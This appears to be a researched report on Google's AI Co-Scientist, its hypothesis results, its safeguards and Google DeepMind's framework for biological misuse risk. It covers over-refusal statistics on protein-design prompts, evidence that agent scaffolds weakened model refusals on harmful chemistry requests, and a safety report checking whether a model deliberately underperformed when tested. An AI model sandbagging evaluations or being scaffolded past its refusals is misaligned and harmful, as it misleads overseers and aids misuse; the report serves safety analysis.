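# Google's AI Co-Scientist and Google DeepMind's account of its biological misuse risk

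## What Co-Scientist is and what it has done

Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that work together to propose research hypotheses, and experiments to test them, in response to a goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Each agent is an instance of a large language model with its own instructions, tools and job. Google announced the system on 19 February 2025 as the "AI co-scientist" and later shortened the name. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) described it as a collaborator for researchers that runs on Gemini 2.0, one generation of Google's large language models.

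A shorter launch notice, Google's *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025), gave the example goal of better understanding how a disease-causing microbe spreads. An answer could help a health agency contain an outbreak, but it could also help someone start one. Knowledge and tools with both beneficial and harmful uses are called dual use. CBRN weapons or threats are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, measured against a stated baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine. Any estimate of Co-Scientist's uplift has to start from what the system does and how good its ideas are.

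### From research goal to ranked hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the system's design. *Nature* published it on 19 May 2026, fifteen months after the preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025). For the preprint, the researchers asked the system, among other things, to suggest an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and concentrations to test in the laboratory.

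A goal can be that short, or it can be a long document with hundreds of earlier papers attached. The system first turns it into a configuration consisting of the scientist's preferences, the constraints on possible experiments, and the criteria for judging a hypothesis. The default criteria are fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. A Supervisor agent then breaks the work into tasks, queues them and assigns them to six kinds of specialised agent, which work in parallel.

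The Generation agent searches the web, reads and summarises papers, and drafts the first hypotheses, which it refines by simulating debates between experts. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews each hypothesis quickly, without web search, to discard flawed or unoriginal ideas and make a preliminary safety check. It then reviews the remaining hypotheses in full against the literature. In a deeper check, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and assesses each separately. For a leukaemia drug, one assumption might be that the cancer cells depend on the protein the drug blocks. A wrong assumption invalidates the hypothesis only if the central idea depends on it; otherwise, a later revision can correct the error.

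The Ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses that remain. It compares them in pairs and scores them with Elo ratings, a method from chess. In the standard chess version, a player rated *R*<sub>A</sub> has an expected score against a player rated *R*<sub>B</sub> of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.24. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result is an upset. Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1,200. The system compares leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and weaker ones in a single turn. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are so that the system can remove duplicates and pair similar ones for matches.

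The Evolution agent combines the leading hypotheses, simplifies them, fills their gaps from the literature, or uses them as inspiration for new ideas. The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that recur across reviews and debates, and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round. This feedback does not change the base model, the general language model on which the system runs. Any improvement comes from the scaffolding (the prompts, tools, memory and agent roles around the base model) and from test-time compute, the computing power the system uses while working on a question rather than during training. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the components separately, they found that giving the Reflection agent web search kept out hypotheses that looked novel only because the model had made things up.

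At the end of a run, the scientist receives a research overview from the Meta-review agent and a ranked list of hypotheses with reasons, citations and proposed experiments. People set the goal, can add ideas or criticism during the run, and choose what to test.

### Tests of hypothesis quality

The published scores come from early 2025 and from Gemini 2.0, so they describe that version of the system only.

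The largest test measured whether hypotheses improve as the system computes for longer. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, and divided the hypotheses for each into ten equal batches by time. Both the best Elo rating and the average of the top ten rose from the early batches to the late ones, with no sign of levelling off. But the ratings come from the system's own debates, so the rise means that Gemini rated the later hypotheses higher after revising them in response to its own criticism. Gottweis and Natarajan checked the ratings against GPQA diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This gives some support for using Elo as a guide, although untested hypotheses have no known answers to check the ratings against.

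Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult goals in their own fields and gave their best guess at a solution to each. A tournament compared those guesses with the output of Co-Scientist and five other models: two versions of Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist eventually finished well ahead, again on its own Elo metric, but Gottweis and colleagues note that o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less compute and time. This is a reason not to give the scaffolding too much credit, since newer reasoning models came close without it.

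For 11 of the 15 goals, the researchers who had written them ranked the output of Co-Scientist, the two Gemini models and o1, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best results of the four, with a mean rank of 2.36 and scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Random ranking would give each system an average rank of 2.5, so the lead is narrow, and the sample is very small. The researchers did not assess o3-mini-high or DeepSeek R1, the two models that had come closest to Co-Scientist on Elo. Four language models, acting as judges on all 15 goals, also preferred Co-Scientist. Gottweis and colleagues call for further studies before anyone draws reliable conclusions.

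### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Laboratory experiments are a better test, because their results don't depend on the judge's preferences. To find drugs for leukaemia, the team limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

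The team then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer, and experts picked three from the list. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. KIRA6 worked, but its potency varied between cell lines. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar and of a non-leukaemia control line at 180 nanomolar, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so it took more of the drug to slow those cancers than to harm the control cells. Tests of seven drug combinations also had mixed results. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in one cell line, but in another some worked against each other. The team calls these experiments a viability check, well short of evidence that a treatment would help patients.

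The second validation concerned liver fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the organ. Gary Peltz of Stanford University gave the system a single, carefully prepared prompt about chemical changes that switch genes on or off, and it proposed three classes of drug. Dolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that two classes reduced scarring in organoids, small liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells. A drug from the third class was too toxic to merit further study. Gottweis and Natarajan wrote in February 2025 that all the suggested treatments showed promising activity, but the *Nature* paper reports that two of three did.

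Peltz also chose two targets of his own, both with more support in the literature, but neither reduced fibrosis in the same test. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, but only two of them had directly studied vorinostat. This is the clearest case of the system finding a lead that a specialist had passed over, although three ideas from the system and two from Peltz are too few to show how often that happens.

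Six of eleven candidates worked, counting single drugs for leukaemia and drug classes for the liver. Apart from the two that Peltz chose, there is no comparable figure for candidates that experts choose unaided. Experts also filtered the system's lists before any lab testing, so the successes came from the system and its users together.

### The gene-transfer result and the dispute over its novelty

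The best-known result came from a question that the researchers asking it had already answered. José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, had spent years studying a family of mobile genetic elements that occur in many species of bacteria and travel in virus-like particles. They wanted to know how the elements cross between species, given that phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, usually infect only one or a few. The team had found that the elements build their own particle heads and attach them to tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria.

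When Google asked the group to test its system, Penadés gave it a question the group had already explored, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The group had not yet published its experimental answer. Two days later the system returned five ranked hypotheses, the first of which was that the heads interact with a wide range of phage tails. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of the other hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories. The journal *Cell* published that paper and the experimental study in 2025.

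News coverage, such as the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, compared the system's two days with a decade of work. The comparison overstates the system's contribution, because the decade included the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be true. According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, Penadés's team made the narrower claim that an early hint could have saved years, though the experiments would still have been necessary.

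A more serious objection is that published work already pointed to the answer. Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that these elements make their own heads and need only phage tails to spread. The group had not published its finding that the tails could come from phages of different species. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the researchers also gave the system Costa's introduction and his list of references along with their question. A reference list narrows an enormous literature to the relevant papers, and an introduction by someone who knows the answer may frame the problem in a way that favours it.

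Penadés at first suspected that Google had access to his research, but when he emailed to ask, Google replied that it did not, Live Science reports. There is less dispute about Co-Scientist's use of published work. Gottweis and Natarajan credit the result to decades of open-access literature, and Costa described the system's value as bringing together the available evidence. Dolan writes that other leading models failed to produce the correct hypothesis when the Imperial team tried them. The result can fairly be described as a short inference from public findings rather than a repetition of them, and the competing models of early 2025 missed it. The ability to make such inferences is still relevant to dual use, because the parts of a harmful idea could also be scattered across papers that are each harmless.

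Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. She criticized the 2025 study as "more of a showcase paper", short on technical detail and too resource-intensive for other scientists to replicate without Google. The *Nature* version includes the agents' prompts and pseudocode for their logic, which partly addresses her complaint about detail, but the resources needed for a full run remain a barrier.

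### Access and the current base model

At launch, Google restricted Co-Scientist to trusted testers, who are researchers and organisations with limited early access. Research organisations could apply to join. Wider access began with the *Nature* publication on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced that individual researchers would get the system through Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool on the Google Labs website and part of a collection called Gemini for Science. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, invited researchers to register their interest and said that Google would open access gradually. Companies and public bodies get access separately through a private preview on Google Cloud, whose users include the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories. On 9 June 2026, Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating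 with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* still said that Co-Scientist "will be available to researchers" through Hypothesis Generation.

Neither of the May announcements specifies which version of Gemini the tool uses. Gottweis and colleagues say that the scaffolding works with any capable model, and they expect better hypotheses from newer ones, including Gemini 3 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Hypothesis Generation uses a newer Gemini, the scores from early 2025 probably understate what it can now do. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar multi-agent system, Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, which also analyses experimental data and runs on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

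## The safeguards in Co-Scientist and how Google tested them

Google's fullest account of the system's safety is a supplementary note to the *Nature* paper. In it, Gottweis and colleagues distinguish safety risks, which come from dual use, from ethical risks, which come from research that breaks the norms of its field.

They write that scientific AI needs technical safeguards against unethical questions, malicious users and the extraction of dangerous knowledge. One approach they discuss is to have language models judge both requests and output, since checking an answer takes less computation than producing one. They consider expert involvement crucial because such models may disagree with human experts in specialised fields. They also expect that recognising malicious use in a particular science may take dedicated work, beyond improvements to the base model.

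The note repeats the safety section of the February 2025 preprint almost word for word. It still names Gemini 2.0 as the base model and cites the same safety test. The main change is that the item on access no longer mentions trusted testers. The launch announcement by Gottweis and Natarajan did not discuss dual use.

### Checks during a run

When a scientist submits a research goal, Co-Scientist automatically reviews its safety and rejects it if it looks potentially unsafe. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced the addition of custom classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit the unsafe information that reaches the user. It did not explain whether flagged goals are refused automatically or sent to a person. A check on the goal can miss a harmful purpose that the user's text doesn't reveal.

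An acceptable goal can still lead to a dangerous idea, so safety is also one of the five default criteria for hypotheses. Research into why a treatment fails, for instance, might suggest how to make it fail. If a hypothesis looks unsafe, the system keeps it out of the tournament however novel it is, stops developing it and does not show it to the user. Gottweis and colleagues define the criterion broadly, as preventing output that enables "unsafe, unethical, or harmful research", which leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

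The Reflection agent's preliminary safety check runs without web search, so it relies on what the base model learned in training and could miss a danger that only becomes apparent from recent or obscure papers. This gap matters because Co-Scientist's main strength is connecting scattered papers. The later, full review does search the literature, but Gottweis and colleagues describe it as a check of correctness, quality and novelty, and do not mention safety. However, the Evolution agent's revised hypotheses go back to the Reflection agent as new ideas, so a hypothesis that becomes dangerous through revision should be checked again. The Reflection agent runs on the same base model as the agent that wrote the hypothesis, so it may miss the same dangers.

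The published pseudocode omits both the screening of goals and the step that excludes unsafe hypotheses. It is a simplified outline, so the omission doesn't mean the real system lacks these checks, but outside researchers can't use the pseudocode to study how the checks work.

During a run, the Meta-review agent's overview of research directions lets the system check for safety concerns that would not be apparent from any single hypothesis. If the system detects one, it alerts the user. An alert helps a well-meaning researcher who has unintentionally moved into dangerous research, but it does little to stop a user who wants the dangerous result. Gottweis and colleagues do not mention stopping the run or notifying Google.

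The system also logs all its activity and the reasoning behind its decisions, including the safety reviews. The logs help investigators reconstruct what happened and may deter users who know that Google can identify them, but they don't block anything. Their value depends on someone reading them, and the note does not specify who audits them or how often. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that scientific assistants may need manual review of uncertain outputs, but they do not list it among Co-Scientist's current safeguards.

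### The base model's own refusals

Gottweis and colleagues also count the existing safety evaluations and safeguards of Gemini, the base model, as one of Co-Scientist's protections. This assumes that a model will refuse the same requests inside the scaffolding as it does alone.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested that assumption on other systems. The researchers put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four of OpenAI's GPT models, first to the models alone and then to the models inside five scientific agent systems. In the worst combination of model and system, the share of plainly worded requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three tries rose from 2% to 72%. Other combinations showed little change or a small improvement, and the newest model gave harmful answers to plain requests no more often inside any of the five systems than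 alone. Under more persistent attacks, however, all five systems made that model less safe too.

Lee and colleagues did not test Co-Scientist or Gemini, and they did not cover biology. They also used language models rather than chemists to judge whether the answers were harmful. Co-Scientist has its own checks on top of the base model's refusals. Still, the results are a good reason to test the safety of the whole Co-Scientist system rather than rely on a safety test of Gemini alone.

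### The test with 1,200 harmful goals

Google published one such test in the February 2025 preprint. Gottweis and colleagues used the most capable language models available to compile 1,200 adversarial research goals of varying complexity across 40 biomedical and scientific topics. They then tested whether Co-Scientist would reject these goals, and it rejected all of them. The team did not publish the goals because they are sensitive, but offered to share them on request.

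Some simple statistics show how much a perfect score can establish. If a system fails on a proportion *p* of goals, its chance of getting through *n* independent goals without a failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For 1,200 goals, that chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.25%. So if the goals were a random sample of the harmful goals people might submit, the true failure rate would very probably be under 0.25%. The evidence for a single topic is much weaker, because each topic had only 30 goals on average, and a perfect score on 30 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

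However, the goals were not a random sample. Language models helped compile them, so they may resemble one another or be unusually easy for another language model to recognise. Google was sensible to withhold them, since a list of dangerous research goals could help someone who intends harm, but readers therefore can't judge how hard the goals were to recognise.

The test measured whether Co-Scientist, running on Gemini 2.0, refused recognisably harmful goals. It did not measure how the system handles a harmful aim split into harmless-looking parts, or uplift, since a count of refusals does not show how much the system would help with a goal it accepted. Gottweis and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that safe goals can lead to unsafe hypotheses. They recommend testing each component separately, including the checks on intermediate and final hypotheses, but their published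 result covers only the detection of unsafe goals.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported further extensive safety evaluations, both internal and external, and independent evaluations of CBRN misuse. It used the findings to develop the custom classifiers, which suggests that the evaluators found weaknesses the earlier perfect score had not revealed. The announcement does not name the evaluators or give their methods or results, so outsiders can't tell how serious any weaknesses were or how well the classifiers fixed them.

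### The cost of refusing too much

Gottweis and colleagues give no figure for how often Co-Scientist rejects legitimate research. The score of 1,200 out of 1,200 doesn't measure this, because a system that rejected every research goal would have scored the same. Co-Scientist did accept some goals, as it completed runs on the 203 in the test of computing time.

Research on antimicrobial resistance shows why that figure matters. The mobile genetic elements that Penadés and Costa study can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance, and they occur in bacteria that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. A filter that rejected every request on those subjects would have blocked the question behind Co-Scientist's best-known result. Scientists have to understand how resistance spreads to slow it, but the same knowledge could in principle help someone spread it, so the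 topic alone can't determine whether a request is acceptable.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on protein-design prompts and found refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. The 141 prompts were written in matched groups of three. The task stayed the same within each group, but the target protein was benign, borderline or dual-use, depending mainly on the organism it came from.

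A high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. To measure how well a model separates riskier prompts from benign ones, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's *J*, a standard statistic for diagnostic tests:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Here sensitivity is the share of riskier prompts that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of benign prompts that it answers. A model that separates the two perfectly has a *J* of 1, and one that refuses everything or answers everything has a *J* of 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. *J* is also an imperfect measure of safety, because many of the dual-use prompts described legitimate research that a system might reasonably help with.

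The 1,200 goals give an estimate only of the sensitivity of Co-Scientist's safeguards. Estimating specificity would require a matching set of legitimate goals on the same subjects, and antimicrobial resistance would be an obvious subject to include.

Weidener and colleagues also point out that one refusal can end the whole job in a multi-step pipeline. Co-Scientist has a less visible version of this problem because it does not show users the hypotheses it excludes as unsafe. A researcher may never learn that a false alarm removed the most useful idea. Someone who checks the record of the system's reasoning could find such errors.

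How much refusal of legitimate research to accept is partly a matter of values. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another comparison of models on biological tasks, found significant refusal rates even for routine work, and large differences between providers. It concludes that no single refusal profile is correct. It also treats refusal as one of several layers of protection, alongside DNA order screening, oversight by institutional biosafety bodies and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. The other layers make it easier to justify answering a borderline question. However, DNA screening takes effect only when someone orders material, after a hypothesis generator has already produced its hypotheses.

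### Vetting users

Restricting access lets Google know who is making a request, which the text alone may not show. A question about resistance is less worrying from a hospital microbiology laboratory than from an anonymous account, so a provider that knows its users can refuse fewer requests. Gottweis and colleagues argue that checks on content may need support from trusted testers, access controls and gradual release. They present the Trusted Tester Program as a responsible way to gather feedback on the system's usefulness and robustness, so the program is a form of evaluation as well as a barrier to misuse.

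According to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, individual researchers who register their interest are not guaranteed access. Google selects the users, but the page does not give its criteria. Selected users can have three standard runs and one advanced run in progress at a time. Google attributes this limit to the computing power each run needs, but the limit also slows down anyone who wants to submit many goals.

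Vetting establishes people's identity more reliably than their intent. Trained scientists with laboratory access pass most easily, and they are also the people best able to act on a dangerous idea. Strict selection may exclude legitimate researchers at small or little-known institutions. Vetting users also doesn't control who reads the system's output, because Google lets users of Hypothesis Generation share a report through a public link.

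Contract terms add some protection, but Google has loosened them for its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) barred customers from using Co-Scientist in ways that broke laws on scientific research, including biosafety laws, and from passing its output to third parties without permission. The biosafety clause was still in the terms in April 2026, but the current version omits it, and the only ban specific to Co-Scientist concerns academic dishonesty. The ban on sharing output no longer applies when customers use Co-Scientist through Google's agent platform. Removing the biosafety clause probably has little practical effect, because Google's general policies on acceptable and prohibited use still apply and biosafety law binds users regardless of the contract.

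Google has a separate policy on the intended use of the experimental tools on Google Labs (Google, 2026). The policy describes the tools as suitable for scientific researchers and makes users responsible for any further testing of a hypothesis, but it does not mention weapons or dual use.

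## How the Frontier Safety Framework applies to Co-Scientist

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has published four versions of the framework since May 2024, and none mentions Co-Scientist. How the framework applies to Co-Scientist therefore depends on what Google requires of Gemini, the model it runs on, and on whether an assessment of Gemini also covers Co-Scientist.

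### The biological threshold since 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had two biological CCLs. A model would reach the first by significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the second by significantly helping an expert (someone with at least a PhD) develop a new one. Google DeepMind thought that non-experts lacked the knowledge to develop many known threats, and that a model could supply it. It also worried that an expert's discovery could lead to an exceptionally severe attack or accident.

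Co-Scientist is for trained researchers and evaluates its hypotheses partly on novelty, so the expert level would have suited it best. But on 4 February 2025, fifteen days before it announced the system, Google DeepMind replaced both levels with a single one for all CBRN threats in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). A model would reach this level if it gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Co-Scientist did not fit that wording well, because protocols are step-by-step laboratory instructions rather than hypotheses.

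Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, removed the reference to protocols and extended the level to actors with medium resources. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dated 17 April 2026, keeps the September definition. A model reaches the CBRN CCL if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 also adds a lower CBRN threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

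### What the current threshold measures

Google does not define "low to medium resourced". The phrase ordinarily refers to money, equipment and organisation rather than training, so it could include a skilled biologist working alone on a small budget but not a state weapons programme.

Dropping the expert level therefore removed the separate test of whether a model helps experts discover something new, though the framework still covers experts. A model could give novices little help and experts a lot. Google would now notice this only if its reference scenarios, the attack scenarios it evaluates against, include trained people pursuing new ideas. The framework does not list these scenarios. Google's choice is in line with the rest of the industry. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an emerging consensus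 on a core threshold, which concerns uplift to non-experts.

The phrase "expected harm" gives a reason to include experts anyway. Expected harm is the severity of an outcome weighted by its probability. If a scenario *s* would cause harm *H*<sub>*s*</sub>, and has probability *p*<sub>*s*</sub> with generative AI and *q*<sub>*s*</sub> without it, the additional expected harm is

Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (*p*<sub>*s*</sub> − *q*<sub>*s*</sub>) *H*<sub>*s*</sub>.

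Google publishes neither a formula nor a figure for "severe", but the standard meaning is expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people by 1 percentage point, it adds one expected death a year. If it raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by only 0.01 percentage points, it adds 100. A little help to a few experts who could carry out the larger attack could therefore matter more than a lot of help to many amateurs.

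Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a new model can reach the threshold even if it adds little to the previous one.

Google does consider other AI models later, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to increase the risk. That is a fair way to estimate the effect of one release, but if every company reasons like this, each can justify its release by pointing to the others. Google warns that some of its mitigations will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

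### From evaluation to release

Google normally assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. The assessment begins with early warning evaluations, which test for the capabilities that particular threats would require. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with help from internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of mitigations. But if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it makes sense when a test proves too easy, but having this option means an alert does not commit Google to stronger safeguards.

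Google uses two kinds of mitigation for a model that reaches the CCL. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft and tampering. Deployment measures include safety training, monitoring and identity checks on users. Google then tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this risk is acceptable. A model that reaches only the TCL goes through a similar process without a safety case.

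Google says "the appropriate governance function" makes the final decision. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve response plans, but it names none in version 3.1. A model below both thresholds needs no such decision, because Google treats the model's risk as acceptable for the purposes of the framework.

### Whether an assessment of Gemini covers Co-Scientist

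Version 1.0 of the framework addressed risks "at the model level". Later versions define critical capability levels (CCLs) for "models or systems", but the assessment procedure is still organized around models. Google assesses new frontier models and checks later versions of those models for significant gains, typically after further training. Co-Scientist improves Gemini's performance without any training, so the framework does not expressly require a new assessment when Google builds or improves the scaffolding.

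Google tries to cover such systems when it evaluates the model. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the results also reflect what people are likely to build. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework mentioned scaffolding but not inference compute, also called test-time compute. The addition is relevant to Co-Scientist because its hypotheses kept improving, by its own ratings, as it ran for longer.

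This approach is efficient in principle. Many products run on Gemini, and if Gemini stays below the CCL with the best scaffolding available, it should also stay below it with anything weaker. The reasoning fails if the evaluators use scaffolding that does worse than Co-Scientist at a relevant task. Google owns both systems, so it could check this by running its CBRN evaluations on Co-Scientist itself.

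Elsewhere in the framework, Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly says that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory work, and that this could create new routes to harm. An evaluation of Gemini without those tools could miss such a route.

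Footnote 4 of version 3.1 adds an exception for low-risk external deployments, which are small, private releases to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers. Google may skip the capability assessment for these only if its governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. How strict this exception is depends on the reviewers who apply it, and the framework does not commit Google to publishing their decisions.

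Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when Google first released Co-Scientist to trusted testers in February 2025. It required a review of the safety case only before a model became generally available. In version 3.0, Google extended that requirement to every external release of a model at a CCL.

### An example with three releases

Suppose that Google offers Co-Scientist to fifty vetted laboratories, then opens it to the public, and finally moves it to a stronger Gemini.

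For the fifty laboratories, the requirements depend on the base model. If Google has already assessed and released that Gemini model, the new scaffolding doesn't require another assessment. If the model is new, Google could use footnote 4, but only if fifty laboratories count as a small number, which the framework doesn't define. The reviewers would then have to consider what someone in one of those laboratories could do with a model at the CCL.

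Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google's October safety report on Argon includes a CBRN assessment, so Google can restrict a model's first release and still examine its biological capabilities.

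Opening Co-Scientist to the public would end the exception, so its Gemini model would need a full assessment if it had not already had one. If the model was already public and below both thresholds, Google could open Co-Scientist to everyone without another assessment under the framework. The size of the audience would matter only if the model had reached a threshold, because Google would then consider the scope of the release when estimating the remaining risk.

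Google would need to fully assess the stronger Gemini if it were a new frontier model. If it were a revised version of the old one, Google would repeat the assessment only after finding a gain in capability that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. In both cases Google would be assessing Gemini rather than Co-Scientist, and it might finish before Co-Scientist switched to the new model. The same scaffolding could also improve a stronger model more than it improved a weaker one, so a direct test of the old Co-Scientist would not establish how the new one performs.

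### Google's findings for Gemini

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached the critical threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). King cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development, and said that Google would not launch a model at a CCL without appropriate mitigations. The statement came eight months after Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so it should also hold for Gemini 3 Pro. It covers only the CCL, so a model could still have reached the alert threshold or the TCL.

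King spoke before the release of Gemini 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Argon against both the CBRN CCL and the TCL, and includes independent external testing. It also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

In November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* the release of a newer model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Under the framework, Google could release Carbon that widely only if it judged the model below the CBRN CCL or had accepted a safety case for it.

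The CBRN part of the Argon report has no section on Co-Scientist, and no published assessment under the framework appears to name the system. The closest thing to such an assessment is the set of unpublished CBRN evaluations from May 2026, but it is unclear whether the evaluators compared Co-Scientist with the CCL.

Some outside criticism concerns the evaluations that all such frameworks rely on. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether AI companies' tests capture a model's real potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. Google has not answered them directly, but in version 3.1 of its framework it accepts that the science is immature and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also says it draws on external evaluations and on monitoring after release. These can correct a misleading test, though monitoring can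 do so only once people are using the model.

### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the company's threshold. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons.

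OpenAI also activated biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI expected creating a biological weapon to take weeks or months of sustained work with an AI system, so the company focused on detecting prolonged misuse rather than blocking every potentially dangerous question. Co-Scientist's logs would allow similar detection if someone looked for patterns across a user's runs.

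Google's rule requires a safety case once an assessment indicates that a model has reached the CCL, whereas Anthropic acted because it could not show that its model was below the threshold. When the evidence is unclear, the two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model. Google's approach is more likely to introduce safeguards too late, though less likely to restrict legitimate research unnecessarily. Google reduces the risk of delay by using an alert threshold and applying some mitigations before a model reaches a CCL.

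OpenAI has also begun to test abilities close to those that Co-Scientist offers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory evaluation of whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in published papers. In a second evaluation, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to develop new methods in computational biology, which are scored separately for novelty and accuracy. OpenAI included it because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. A similar concern was behind the expert level that Google DeepMind dropped in 2025.

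### The bioresilience programme

Google also argues that the models that create biological risks can help defend against them. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google's drug-discovery affiliate Isomorphic Labs, sets out a joint programme to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The two companies report more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous year.

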